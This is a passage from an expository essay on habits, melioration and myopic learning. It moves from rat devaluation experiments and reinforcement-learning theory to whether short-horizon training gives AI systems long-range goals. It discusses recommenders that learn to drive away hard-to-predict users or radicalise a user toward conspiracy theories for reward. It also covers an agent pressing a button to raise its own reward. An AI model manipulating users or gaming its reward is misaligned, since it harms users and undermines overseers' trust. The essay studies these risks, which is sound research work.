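1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind, which arrived whether or not they pressed.
2. With the lever absent, the experimenters gave the rats one of the foods and then made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. Some rats came to dislike the food they had worked for, while the control rats came to dislike the free food.
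3. The lever returned, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

The control rats had also been ill and lost their taste for a food, so sickness or a general loss of appetite couldn't explain a difference between the groups. The last step also had to leave out food, because if a press had delivered a disgusting pellet, the law of effect could have weakened pressing directly. Without food, a rat could respond to the devaluation only by combining two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is now bad.

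The rats that disliked the food they had earned pressed less than the controls. Both groups had been rewarded for pressing in the same way, so they would have pressed equally if they had learned only a bond between lever and press. The rats had evidently learned something about what the lever produced, and by the definition used here their pressing was goal-directed. The goal was short-term, since the pellet arrived almost as soon as the rat pressed.

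Adams then found in 1982 that longer training could remove this sensitivity. After 100 rewarded presses, rats pressed less when the pellets had become aversive. After 500, they pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. The overtrained rats had also learned to dislike the food. They kept pressing for pellets they would refuse to eat, so the pellets' current value to them apparently did not affect their pressing. This makes the press a *habit*, a response that past outcomes strengthened and that persists when the outcome is no longer wanted.

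During training, an observer taking the intentional stance would have said that both groups wanted pellets, and only the devaluation test separated them.

### What turns an action into a habit

Dickinson argued in 1985 that a rat's behaviour becomes habitual when the rat stops experiencing a connection between how fast it presses and how much food it gets, not because of the amount of training itself. Early in training, its pressing rate varies, and it gets more food when it presses more. After long training it presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences that connection. As this account predicts, schedules with a weak connection between pressing and food produce habits even after brief training.

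Two common reward schedules show the difference. On a *ratio schedule*, food depends on the number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets about twice as much food. On an *interval schedule*, the next pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster earns very little extra food. Rats are generally more sensitive to devaluation after ratio training. Klossek and colleagues found something similar in 2011 with children, who learned two actions that each played a different video clip. Children who had chosen between the actions during training avoided the one for a clip they had grown tired of, while children who had practised one action at a time chose both equally.

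Later experiments also count against a simple rule that more practice means more habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn pellets on an interval schedule only while a tone was on. They pressed about 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and at most 10 times a minute outside it. Making the pellets aversive still reduced their pressing after 4, 22 or even 66 sessions, although pressing triggered by a tone looks like the kind of response that should become a habit.

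*On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports a similar result in rats working for alcohol. Letting the rats drink alcohol just before the test reduced their pressing for it, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. This is less surprising on Dickinson's account, because the rats were on a ratio schedule. Individual rats also differed widely, with some becoming more sensitive to the pre-test drinking over time and others less.

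Habits can also form quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. Rats trained this way were sensitive to devaluation after one session but lost that sensitivity within six. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes learning that starts out insensitive to devaluation, the reverse of the order Adams found. The conditions of training affect whether a habit forms, but no known rule predicts the result in every case.

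### What continued pressing can and cannot show

A devaluation test is more informative when the rat presses less, because the rat must then have used some knowledge of the outcome. If it keeps pressing, it may be acting out of habit, or the experiment may have failed to change what it believes about the food.

A rat often has to taste a food in a new state before it learns that the food is worth less in that state. So a rat that has only eaten pellets while hungry may keep working for them when it is full, because it doesn't yet know how little it will enjoy them. This rat has a goal, but its estimate of that goal's value is outdated. Such estimates have sometimes explained apparent effects of overtraining. In one series of experiments, overtrained rats kept pressing for pellets when full because they had eaten so many while hungry. Their pressing became sensitive to the pellets' lower value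 once they had eaten them enough times when full.

Dezfouli and Balleine proposed that an animal can also choose a whole sequence of movements for its result, then carry it out without evaluating each movement. For example, the animal might approach the lever, press it and go to the food tray. The press would be automatic even though the animal had chosen the sequence to reach a goal.

Experimenters can rule out some other explanations for continued pressing. *Stimulus control of habits* gave rats two levers and used signals to show which one would produce a reward. The rats' responses were specific to the signals and insensitive to devaluation, which would be hard to explain as general restlessness. De Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to produce habits in people in the laboratory had failed to show that longer training made participants less sensitive to devaluation.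 So habits are real, but a single instance of continued pressing is weak evidence of a habit.

### Stored values and internal models

In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed a computational account of the difference. A *model-free* learner stores an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. A *model-based* learner stores which situations its actions lead to and what those situations are worth, and uses this to work out the value of an action when it needs to choose.

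Suppose a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat and half of its presses produce one. A model-free learner can update the stored value of pressing, Q, after every press:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast it learns. Over many presses, Q settles around 5. The learner doesn't have to store whether the 5 came from pellets, sugar water or anything else. Daw and colleagues used a related method, temporal-difference learning, which can also assign value to actions several steps before a reward.

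Now suppose the pellet becomes worthless while the rat is away from the lever. A model-based learner recalculates the value of pressing as ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 and has no reason to press. A model-free learner still has Q = 5, because nothing has happened to update it. If the test provides no food and α is 0.1, Q falls to 4.5 after one press and about 1.7 after ten. It falls by the same amount for a rat that still likes pellets, so the two model-free rats press equally, as Adams's overtrained rats did.

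Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain uses both methods and relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. Early in training, that is the one from looking ahead through a model, which makes better use of a few experiences. Later, the stored values have become accurate, while looking ahead still introduces errors at every step. This explains why practice might turn actions into habits, and why behaviour close to the reward, such as going to the food tray, can stay sensitive to the reward's value after pressing the lever has become a habit. Looking only one step ahead introduces little error.

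### The two-step task

Daw and colleagues introduced the *two-step task* in 2011 to measure the two methods in people. A participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a green screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. On the second screen the participant chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

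Suppose someone chooses A, reaches the green screen by an unusual transition, and wins. A model-free learner credits A with the win and becomes more likely to choose it again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of green's value and becomes more likely to choose B, which usually leads to green. If green now offers an 80% chance of winning and pink 40%, then A, which leads to pink 70% of the time and green 30%, gives a 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52 chance of winning. B, with those transition probabilities reversed, gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. The table shows which way each kind of learner shifts its first choice.

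| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual transition, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual transition, no win | Switch | Repeat |

The 17 participants were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, as a model-free learner would, but the transition also affected their choices, as it would for a model-based learner.

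The mixture has other possible explanations. Akam, Costa and Dayan showed in 2015 that a model-free learner can imitate planning if it remembers where the last reward occurred. For example, it can learn the habit of choosing B after a win on green. Conversely, Feher da Silva and Hare's simulations showed in 2020 that a model-based learner with a wrong idea of the task can look partly model-free. Their participants behaved in an almost entirely model-based way after clearer instructions. The pattern of choices alone therefore doesn't establish how a person made them.

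These doubts are about how to classify people and rats. A model-free learner is still possible, because anyone can write down its update rule and run it. Such a learner uses outcomes to improve its behaviour, but its stored values need not represent any outcome it is trying to bring about.

### Matching and melioration

A learner guided by recent rewards can also miss the later effects of its own choices. Richard Herrnstein's work on this began with pigeons that could peck either of two keys for food. In 1961 he found that they divided their pecks in roughly the same proportion as the food they got from each key, a result now known as the *matching law*:

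n₁ / (n₁ + n₂) = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of rewards from them. A pigeon that gets 40 rewards an hour from one key and 20 from the other makes about two thirds of its pecks on the first.

Herrnstein and Vaughan proposed in 1980 that matching results from *melioration*, a steady shift towards whichever option currently gives the better return. A meliorating pigeon shifts towards the first key as long as r₁/n₁ is greater than r₂/n₂. It stops when the two are equal, and rearranging that equality gives the matching law. The pigeon doesn't have to compare the total food it would get from different ways of dividing its pecks.

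In many environments, melioration (choosing the option with the better return now) also gives the better return in the long run. To separate the two, experimenters gave animals one option on a ratio schedule and another on an interval schedule. The best strategy is to work mostly on the ratio option and occasionally visit the interval option to collect rewards that have become available. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) reports that rats and pigeons usually visit the interval option too often and lose between a quarter and a third of the available rewards. Melioration does not perfectly describe even pigeons, since those in a related 1983 experiment fell somewhere between meliorating and getting the most food.

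A simple example shows how large the loss can be. Let x be the share of a learner's last ten choices that went to option A. Suppose A pays 8 − 6x and B pays 6 − 6x. A always pays 2 more than B at the moment of choosing, so a meliorator always chooses A. But each choice of A lowers the later payoffs of both options. Someone who divides their choices in the proportion x gets, on average,

x(8 − 6x) + (1 − x)(6 − 6x) = 6 − 4x.

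Always choosing A therefore earns 2 per choice, while always choosing B earns 6.

Choosing A instead of B once yields 2 more now but raises x by 0.1 for the next ten choices. Each of those choices then yields 0.6 less, for a total loss of 6 and a net loss of 4. Feedback that covers only the present payoff includes the gain of 2 and none of the loss. The loss does appear in the later payoffs, but a learner that doesn't connect them with the earlier choice will treat the drop in both options as unrelated to what it chose.

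A learner could also understand all this and still prefer A because it gives little weight to future rewards. If each choice takes one step, A is better for such a learner whenever its discount factor is below about 0.79. It would then make the same choices as a patient learner that had misunderstood the task.

### Melioration in people

Herrnstein and colleagues describe an experiment from 1986 with nearly the same structure. Seventeen people pressed one of two keys whenever a light came on, earning two cents per press, and then waited for the light to return. The wait was always two seconds shorter after key 1 than after key 2, but both waits grew longer as key 1's share of the last ten presses rose. They had 100 practice presses and then ten minutes to earn as much as they could.

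The best strategy was to press key 2 every time, apart from a negligible effect at the end. No one found it, and all but one person pressed key 1 more often than key 2. More than 40% pressed key 1 at least nine times out of ten. Pressing only key 1 would earn 67% as much as pressing only key 2.

In *Melioration*, Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) apply the same idea to choices that people spread over time, such as how often to exercise or how much to save. They argue that people may predictably make these choices worse, by their own standards, than they could. For example, a person can want to be fit next year and still decide whether to exercise each evening by considering only that evening.

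The participants in the laboratory experiments may have been impatient, or they may have failed to notice how their choices affected later payoffs. Herrnstein and colleagues found more support for the second explanation. In one of their experiments, the two options differed either in how long a coin took to fall or in how much it was worth. People chose the immediately better option almost 80% of the time when it meant a shorter wait, but only about 30% of the time when it meant a more valuable coin. Each coin's value appeared on the screen as a number, which probably made it easier to notice when the values declined. People also did better when payoffs depended on fewer past choices.

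Another of their experiments tested impatience more directly. Each falling coin either added a cent to a person's earnings or took one away. When coins were being lost, choosing the quicker coin led to slower losses overall, so impatience to see a coin fall would have helped. Participants did only slightly better in this version, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many still did poorly when only their last three choices, made over about 15 seconds, mattered.

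The type of payoff also made a large difference in Tunney and Shanks's *A re-examination of melioration and rational choice* (2002), where people chose well for the long run when payoffs varied in size but meliorated when payoffs varied in probability. Practice without rewards overcame this melioration. Extra information about long-run earnings has sometimes done little to help. In *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, Neth, Sims and Gray expected that frequent feedback about possible future earnings might improve people's choices, but people still chose poorly. In a related experiment, 19 of 22 participants leaned towards melioration whatever feedback they received.

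### Could melioration be rational?

Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, asked what someone in such an experiment could reasonably have learned. They gave 12 students 800 choices between two buttons, each of which might pay two cents. If a student had chosen the first button m times in the last ten choices, it paid with probability (2/3)(m/10), and the second paid with probability 1/3 + (2/3)(m/10). The second button was therefore always more likely to pay on the next choice, but a student who always chose it could expect only $5.33, compared with $10.67 for always choosing the first.

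On average, the students chose the button that was better in the long run 46.4% of the time and earned $7.72. Seven favoured the immediately better button more than chance would explain, three favoured the long-run button, and two showed no clear preference.

Sims and colleagues then built a statistical learner to maximise long-run earnings, with no limits on memory or calculation. It had to infer how many past choices mattered, which histories were equivalent and how likely each button was to pay after each kind of history. Ten choices between two buttons can produce 1,024 histories, but these reduce to 11 cases because only the number of times the better button was chosen matters. The learner started without this information.

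When the researchers gave the learner each student's actual choices and rewards, it often reached the wrong conclusion. Halfway through the experiment, the evidence that about half the students had seen made the best strategy look like the worst. When the learner made its own choices, it meliorated too. With random choices, it would have needed more than 20,000 trials to discover the better strategy, which would take a person close to 24 hours in the laboratory.

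Usually choosing the better button doesn't show a person that it is better, because doing so raises the chance of reward on both buttons. An occasional press of the other button is then almost always rewarded, so it looks like the better choice. Making the same choice many times in a row helps much more, because the person then sees what each strategy produces when followed consistently. A learner that did this could understand the task in about as many trials as the students had, but nothing in the task suggests trying it.

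This account also fits the effect of shorter histories. Making payoffs depend on the last five choices instead of ten let the simulated learner improve about a hundred times faster. But the account leaves unexplained why people in several experiments still meliorated to some extent after receiving hints about how the payoffs worked. Sims and colleagues reply that even a learner with a substantial hint needs several thousand trials to learn the payoffs accurately. Their result also depends on which possibilities the learner considers at the start, and people might do better by assuming that payoffs depend on choices in a simple way. They do not extend the argument to smoking, which many people continue despite knowing about the later harm.

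A person who meliorates may therefore have a goal that covers the whole experiment and be wrong about how to reach it, so their short-sighted choices don't show that they care only about the next reward. But melioration doesn't require such a goal. A machine could meliorate by keeping a running average of the recent payoff from each of two options, choosing the option with the higher average, and updating that average after each choice. It would not need to represent total earnings or any future state. So a system can learn from outcomes without representing a goal, although the rats that stopped pressing for spoiled food show that animals can learn from outcomes and also have goals.

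## How can short-range feedback produce long-range behaviour?

A meliorating machine doesn't account for how a choice lowers later payoffs, because each update uses only the payoff that has just arrived. But some training procedures that look equally short-sighted do give the learner information about distant consequences. That information can arrive through a forecast, selection among several learners, repeated retraining, or the way a language model shares its computations between words. These mechanisms can produce far-sighted behaviour even in systems that are much too simple to have a goal.

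### Passing value backwards

Temporal-difference learning, which Daw, Niv and Dayan used in their model of habits, stores an estimated value V(s) for each state s that the learner can be in. When the learner moves from s to a new state s′ and receives the reward r, it makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

As before, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The expression in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one made one step later.

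Suppose a learner moves through three states in a fixed order and receives a reward of 1 when it leaves the last one. All values start at 0. With α = 1, the update becomes V(s) ← r + γV(s′), and with γ = 0.9 the values change as follows.

| | First state | Middle state | Last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one pass | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After two passes | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After three passes | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

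On the first pass, only the last state gains any value, because only that state leads directly to a reward. On the second pass, the learner moves from the middle state into one that it now values at 1, so the middle state becomes worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third pass, the first state becomes worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With γ = 0, the update is V(s) ← r, so the first two states stay at zero however many passes the learner makes.

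Each update in temporal-difference learning reaches only one step ahead and uses a forecast, V(s′), in place of the later reward. The feedback horizon is still the whole chain, because the real reward corrects the forecast for the last state and later passes carry the correction back. The human judge's guess about how today's purchases will affect next year's stamp album gets no such correction. So temporal-difference learning with γ above zero is not an example of long-range behaviour arising from purely local feedback.

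A learner can also wait until the end and use the actual return, which is called the Monte Carlo method. In this chain, that method would find all three values in one pass. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) notes that temporal-difference methods can give less noisy estimates, but that for language models they take a lot of computation and can be unstable.

Suppose that before each pass the learner can take a reward of 0.5 instead of entering the chain, and it compares 0.5 with the stored value of the first state. After exploring the chain three times, it turns down the 0.5, as a patient learner would. But if the reward at the end then disappears, the learner will make three unrewarded trips before the first state's value falls to zero. Like a model-free rat pressing a lever for spoiled pellets, it is relying on a stored value it has not yet corrected.

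*Should I send this notification?* (2022) gives a practical example of what happens at γ = 0, using a system that decides whether to send a message to a user's phone. If the system counts only the immediate response, its best policy is always to send. Too many messages may put the user off, but that effect comes later. Designers usually deal with this by adding hand-written rules on top of the myopic system, and these rules can need frequent retuning.

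### Selection among learners

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee a myopic learner. The paper studies *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own behaviour. For example, a recommender that has to predict clicks can become more accurate by learning what its users like, but also by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. Such shifts aren't always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions also changes its own data if it works, because it prevents collisions.

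Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. They call it *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because its network is too small or its training too short, or simply by chance. The recommender's incentive to drive users away is present if some types of user are easier to predict than others, but it may be hidden from a myopic learner that gets no feedback on how its choices affect who comes back.

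A learner can miss an incentive for many reasons, so the researchers designed two "unit tests", tasks simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both have an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next round's error. The higher prediction therefore reduces the total error over the two rounds if that variance is above 0.25, and a learner that makes it fails the test.

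The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the present round, while cooperating earns 1 more in the next. An agent that always defects gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating is better if the discount factor γ is above ½, and defecting is better if γ is 0. Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE to train agents whose policy was a single number, the probability of defecting. They set γ to 0, so an agent that learned to cooperate failed the test.

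They then added *population-based training* (PBT), which trains many learners at once. After a set interval, PBT ranks the learners by their performance on the interval's last step, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The copies include everything the originals have learned, so PBT can select directly for a behaviour.

Without PBT, the learners passed both tests almost every time. With PBT and a large population, they often failed. Larger populations made failure more likely because they were more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent for PBT to copy. Shorter intervals did too, because they gave PBT more chances to copy.

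One reason is that PBT's ranking reflects more than one round of behaviour. An agent that has cooperated throughout an interval benefits in the last step from having cooperated in the step before. But this can't explain why the agents also learned to cooperate when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation between rounds also contributes, because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so tends to earn more.

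In the paper's example, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns ½ and PBT copies it over another agent. In the next round the original defector earns −½, because it has now defected twice in a row. Once both defectors have dropped to −½, they rank below the cooperators, and PBT starts copying cooperators instead.

Two control experiments distinguished between these explanations. The first replaced PBT with an outer learning process that maximised total reward over the whole interval. Agents then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, as we would expect if the longer timescale was responsible.

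The second control had no outer process and used Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action, again with γ = 0. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −½, so the agent would learn to defect. But when an agent mostly cooperates, its previous move is usually cooperation. If it switches to defecting, it earns ½ for the first defection and −½ for each one after that. Its estimated value for defecting soon falls, and it can go back to cooperating.

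Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This depended on starting the agent with a false memory of defecting and getting a bad result, and on the game treating its previous move as cooperation. Without these artificial conditions, the agents always learned to defect. Where agents learned to cooperate, they continued to do so even when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

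So an agent can give up reward now and earn more later as a result, even though its update rule ignores later reward. Neither kind of agent in this game could have planned for the next round, because the PBT agents' policy was one number with no inputs and the Q-learning agents stored only two values. PBT lengthened the feedback horizon through outer selection, much like the designer who deletes the agents with the thinnest stamp albums every month. The Q-learning agents had no outer selection, and they cooperated because their estimates of what each action was worth were biased.

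Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, which improves that rival's ranking instead of its own. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without PBT. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

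Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increased their interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. A small neural network learned to predict clicks, either alone or in a population of 20 from which PBT selected the most accurate.

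PBT made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and below that level PBT caused less change. The simulation guaranteed some change even without PBT, so the result concerns how much PBT added. Context swapping made no significant difference to the change under PBT, and it slowed learning without PBT. A likely reason is that the copies of the environment drift apart, so a recommendation that suits the users in one copy may not suit those in another.

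### Retraining on long-term results

Companies often retrain a recommender on data from its own earlier use. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that this retraining can make an apparently myopic system behave as though it had been planning ahead. In the system they consider, one part predicts a long-term measure for each video it could show next, such as the total time the user will spend watching videos in the session. The other part shows the video with the highest prediction. YouTube's 2016 recommender optimised watch time over a session in this way.

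Consider a session with two videos. The system can begin with a comedy clip, which people watch for 5 minutes before watching another 5-minute clip. Or it can begin with a documentary, which people watch for only 3 minutes. After the documentary it can show a sequel, which holds them for 12 minutes, or an unrelated clip, which holds them for 3. At first it shows the sequel only 10% of the time. The average session is then 10 minutes if it starts with comedy and

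3 + 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.9 minutes

if it starts with the documentary. After the first retraining, the system therefore starts with comedy, but it has also learned to show the sequel whenever someone has just seen the documentary. If it still tries the documentary occasionally, those sessions now last 15 minutes. After the second retraining, it starts with the documentary.

At each step, the system picks the video with the highest score. It has found the best sequence without comparing sequences. If the score had counted only the minutes spent on the next video, the system would have kept choosing comedy, which gets 5 minutes while the alternative gets 3.

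The system collects new data and retrains its predictor to estimate how good each action is under the current policy, then improves the policy by choosing the action with the highest estimate. Repeating these steps is a form of *policy iteration*, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues show that if the estimates are accurate enough, this process leads to the policy that is best for the long-term measure. They conclude that such a system's effective horizon is the longest horizon among the measures it optimises.

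The argument describes an idealised system. Accurate long-term predictions are hard to make, users change for reasons unrelated to the recommender, and real systems filter and reorder their recommendations. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how much these complications weaken the effect in practice.

Some measures cover weeks or months. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) describes a general move towards such measures and cites podcast recommendations that improved when the platform optimised for engagement over the following 60 days. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports that Spotify successfully optimised one component of its recommender for outcomes over months. It also warns that measuring results becomes cripplingly difficult when interactions run for a long time.

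Jiang and colleagues turned the same idea into a training method for conversational language models. After each batch of conversations, they train a second model to predict Q(s, a), the discounted outcome of the whole conversation if the agent gives response a at point s and then continues with its existing policy. They then train the agent on one response at a time, with Q as the reward. They prove that if the new policy's responses have at least as high an average Q as the old policy's at every point, the new policy does at least as well over the whole conversation. Because Q already includes the result of continuing with the old policy, switching one response to the new policy doesn't worsen the expected outcome, and the same is true of switching each later response in turn.

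They tested the method on six kinds of negotiation between two copies of a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained only one copy. Training had four rounds of 400 conversations each. For comparison, they trained the model on each response separately with γ = 0. The table gives average discounted scores on new negotiations.

| Negotiation | Before training | Trained with γ = 0 | Trained with Q |
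|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Settling five project issues | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Training with Q clearly helped in some negotiations, but made almost no difference in selling an item or dividing camping supplies. Some of the gain came from reaching agreement sooner, since the score discounted later deals, but the deals also improved in all six negotiations. In the job negotiation and the division of books, hats and balls, the model learned to reveal less about its priorities and to concede on minor issues in return for gains on major ones. Nobody had trained it on these tactics directly. This shows that training on single responses can produce strategy across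 a conversation, but the rewards also covered the whole conversation, and the experiment did not test whether the model had goals for anything after the deal.

Retraining can also have this effect when nobody has chosen a measure to optimise. People tend to publish the AI outputs they find useful, and developers then train later models on text from the web. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove that ordinary training on the outputs people keep is a special case of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that strengthens each output in proportion to its reward. An output's reward is effectively 1 if people keep it and 0 if they discard it, so discarded outputs have no influence. The reward therefore depends on whatever leads people to keep an output, which could include consequences that took months to appear, for example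 if people publish only code that has gone on working.

The experiment used a small language model, Qwen3 4B, and a program that checked its answers in place of human users. The model tried 1,000 planning puzzles of each of three kinds, and the researchers trained the next generation on the correct solutions collected so far. After five generations, the model solved about three times as many puzzles of two kinds as it had at the start, and five times as many of the third. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the number rose from 52 to 154. When the researchers didn't select for correct solutions, it rose only to 79, even with more than ten times as much training data.

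The original model mostly found Blocksworld plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35, even though the researchers kept only the shortest correct plan for each puzzle. The model had learned how to solve harder puzzles from its solutions to easier ones. Selection thus extended its competence horizon, at least on the puzzles it had practised on, but not necessarily its goal horizon.

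A system can also affect the distant future without any long-range feedback. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that counts only the next response shows clickbait, which gets more clicks now but makes users lose trust in the service. A recommender with a longer horizon would take that loss into account and favour ordinary news. But a longer horizon can also cause harm. They imagine a user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories until he has seen some. The first one gets a reward of −100 and later ones get 100 each, so turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist increases total reward only for a system that counts at least three steps. We therefore can't infer a system's horizon from its lasting effect on a user.

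### Computing now for later words

Most language models first learn by predicting the next token in existing text, and each prediction is scored on that one token. The feedback can still affect how the network processes earlier tokens. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, compute internal numbers called hidden states at every position in the text, and later positions can use the hidden states from earlier ones. If a hidden state at the 20th token affects the prediction at the 50th, then training on an error at the 50th also changes how the network computes at the 20th.

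Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this as a sum. Let θᵢ be the network's parameters as used at position i, and ℓⱼ the prediction error at position j. The gradient that training follows is

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction. The terms with j > i train the network to compute information for later positions. Wu and colleagues call this *pre-caching* if the information doesn't help with the present prediction. In their alternative explanation, *breadcrumbs*, the network computes only what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful at later positions too.

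To distinguish the two, they trained some transformers "myopically", by removing the terms with j > i. Their first task was artificial: the network reads a series of random numbers x. At each position it usually has to repeat the current number, but with probability p it must instead give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to calculate each one when its number arrives and store the result.

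The ordinary transformers computed the sines in advance. Their errors were between 0.003 and 0.096, while those of the myopic transformers were between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering 0 gives an error of 1.26. The researchers could also read sin(10x) directly from the ordinary transformers' hidden states at the position where x appeared. This was true even at p = 0.01, when a particular sine has about a 90% chance of not being needed at any later position.

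Pre-caching mattered much less in ordinary English. A version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had an average prediction error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could see only the current token had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model still got most of the benefit of earlier text from breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues also estimated that concentrating on the next token and preparing nothing for later ones could have reduced GPT-2's error by only 0.02. In a second set of models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in the larger ones.

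*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) later found a much larger gap in very small models. Models trained on simple children's stories had an error of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, so size is not the only thing that determines how much pre-caching matters. The myopic models still learned grammatical features about as well as normally trained ones, but pre-caching contributed more to a feature that tracked how far into the story a token was.

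Rofin and colleagues identified a third source of apparently useless features. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation that helps at one position also runs at others where it isn't needed. In a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, parameter sharing and pre-caching together explained why the model tracked squares that had no effect on the next legal move.

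They then examined Gemma 2, a larger language model from Google. The features that mattered most for later predictions, compared with the next one, were often related to code and other formal text. But features that served the immediate prediction revealed more than these did about the tokens after the next one, up to five further on. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation and means that we can't assume a model is preparing for a future word just because we can predict that word from its hidden states.

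The task also affects how far ahead a model's hidden states carry information. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed hidden states into short codes and measured how much the codes from before an answer revealed about the codes from later in the answer. The connection was mostly with the next token when the model had to produce strings that followed a simple grammar, but it extended further when the model had to find a path through a network of points. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made them only modestly less myopic. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use these measurements to compare tasks, not as a direct measure of planning.

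Pre-caching also differs from steering the future. The training text already exists, so a model's prediction at one position doesn't affect the words that follow. Training can strengthen a computation because it helps to predict later words, but it can't favour a prediction because it makes those words easier to predict. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to influence later words is absent, not just hidden. It appears when a model writes its own text and training rewards the finished answer, because each word then affects the ones after it.

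## Does training on bounded tasks favour goals that reach beyond them?

The agents that learned to cooperate with themselves stored only one or two numbers, so it would be odd to say they wanted anything. A more capable stamp agent could want many stamps by tonight, a high reward this evening or the largest album of all time, and we might not be able to tell which from its rewards alone. Researchers disagree about which goals training would tend to produce. They disagree partly about what reward does to a network, and partly about what determines which goal it learns when several earn equal reward.

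### Does an agent come to want its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner describes someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby. These thoughts are about pizza and friends, so strengthening them doesn't create a desire for reward. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the brain would strengthen that thought, and the person might gradually come to care more about reward itself.

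Early in training, the stamp agent might recognise cheap listings and compare prices, and the evening's reward would strengthen the computations that do this. Suppose the agent later works out that pressing a certain button would raise its reward. It has never chosen an action for the sake of reward, so on Turner's account it has no inclination to press the button. If it cares about stamps and can predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of collecting stamps, it will avoid doing so. Turner expects reward to become only a secondary motive for such agents.

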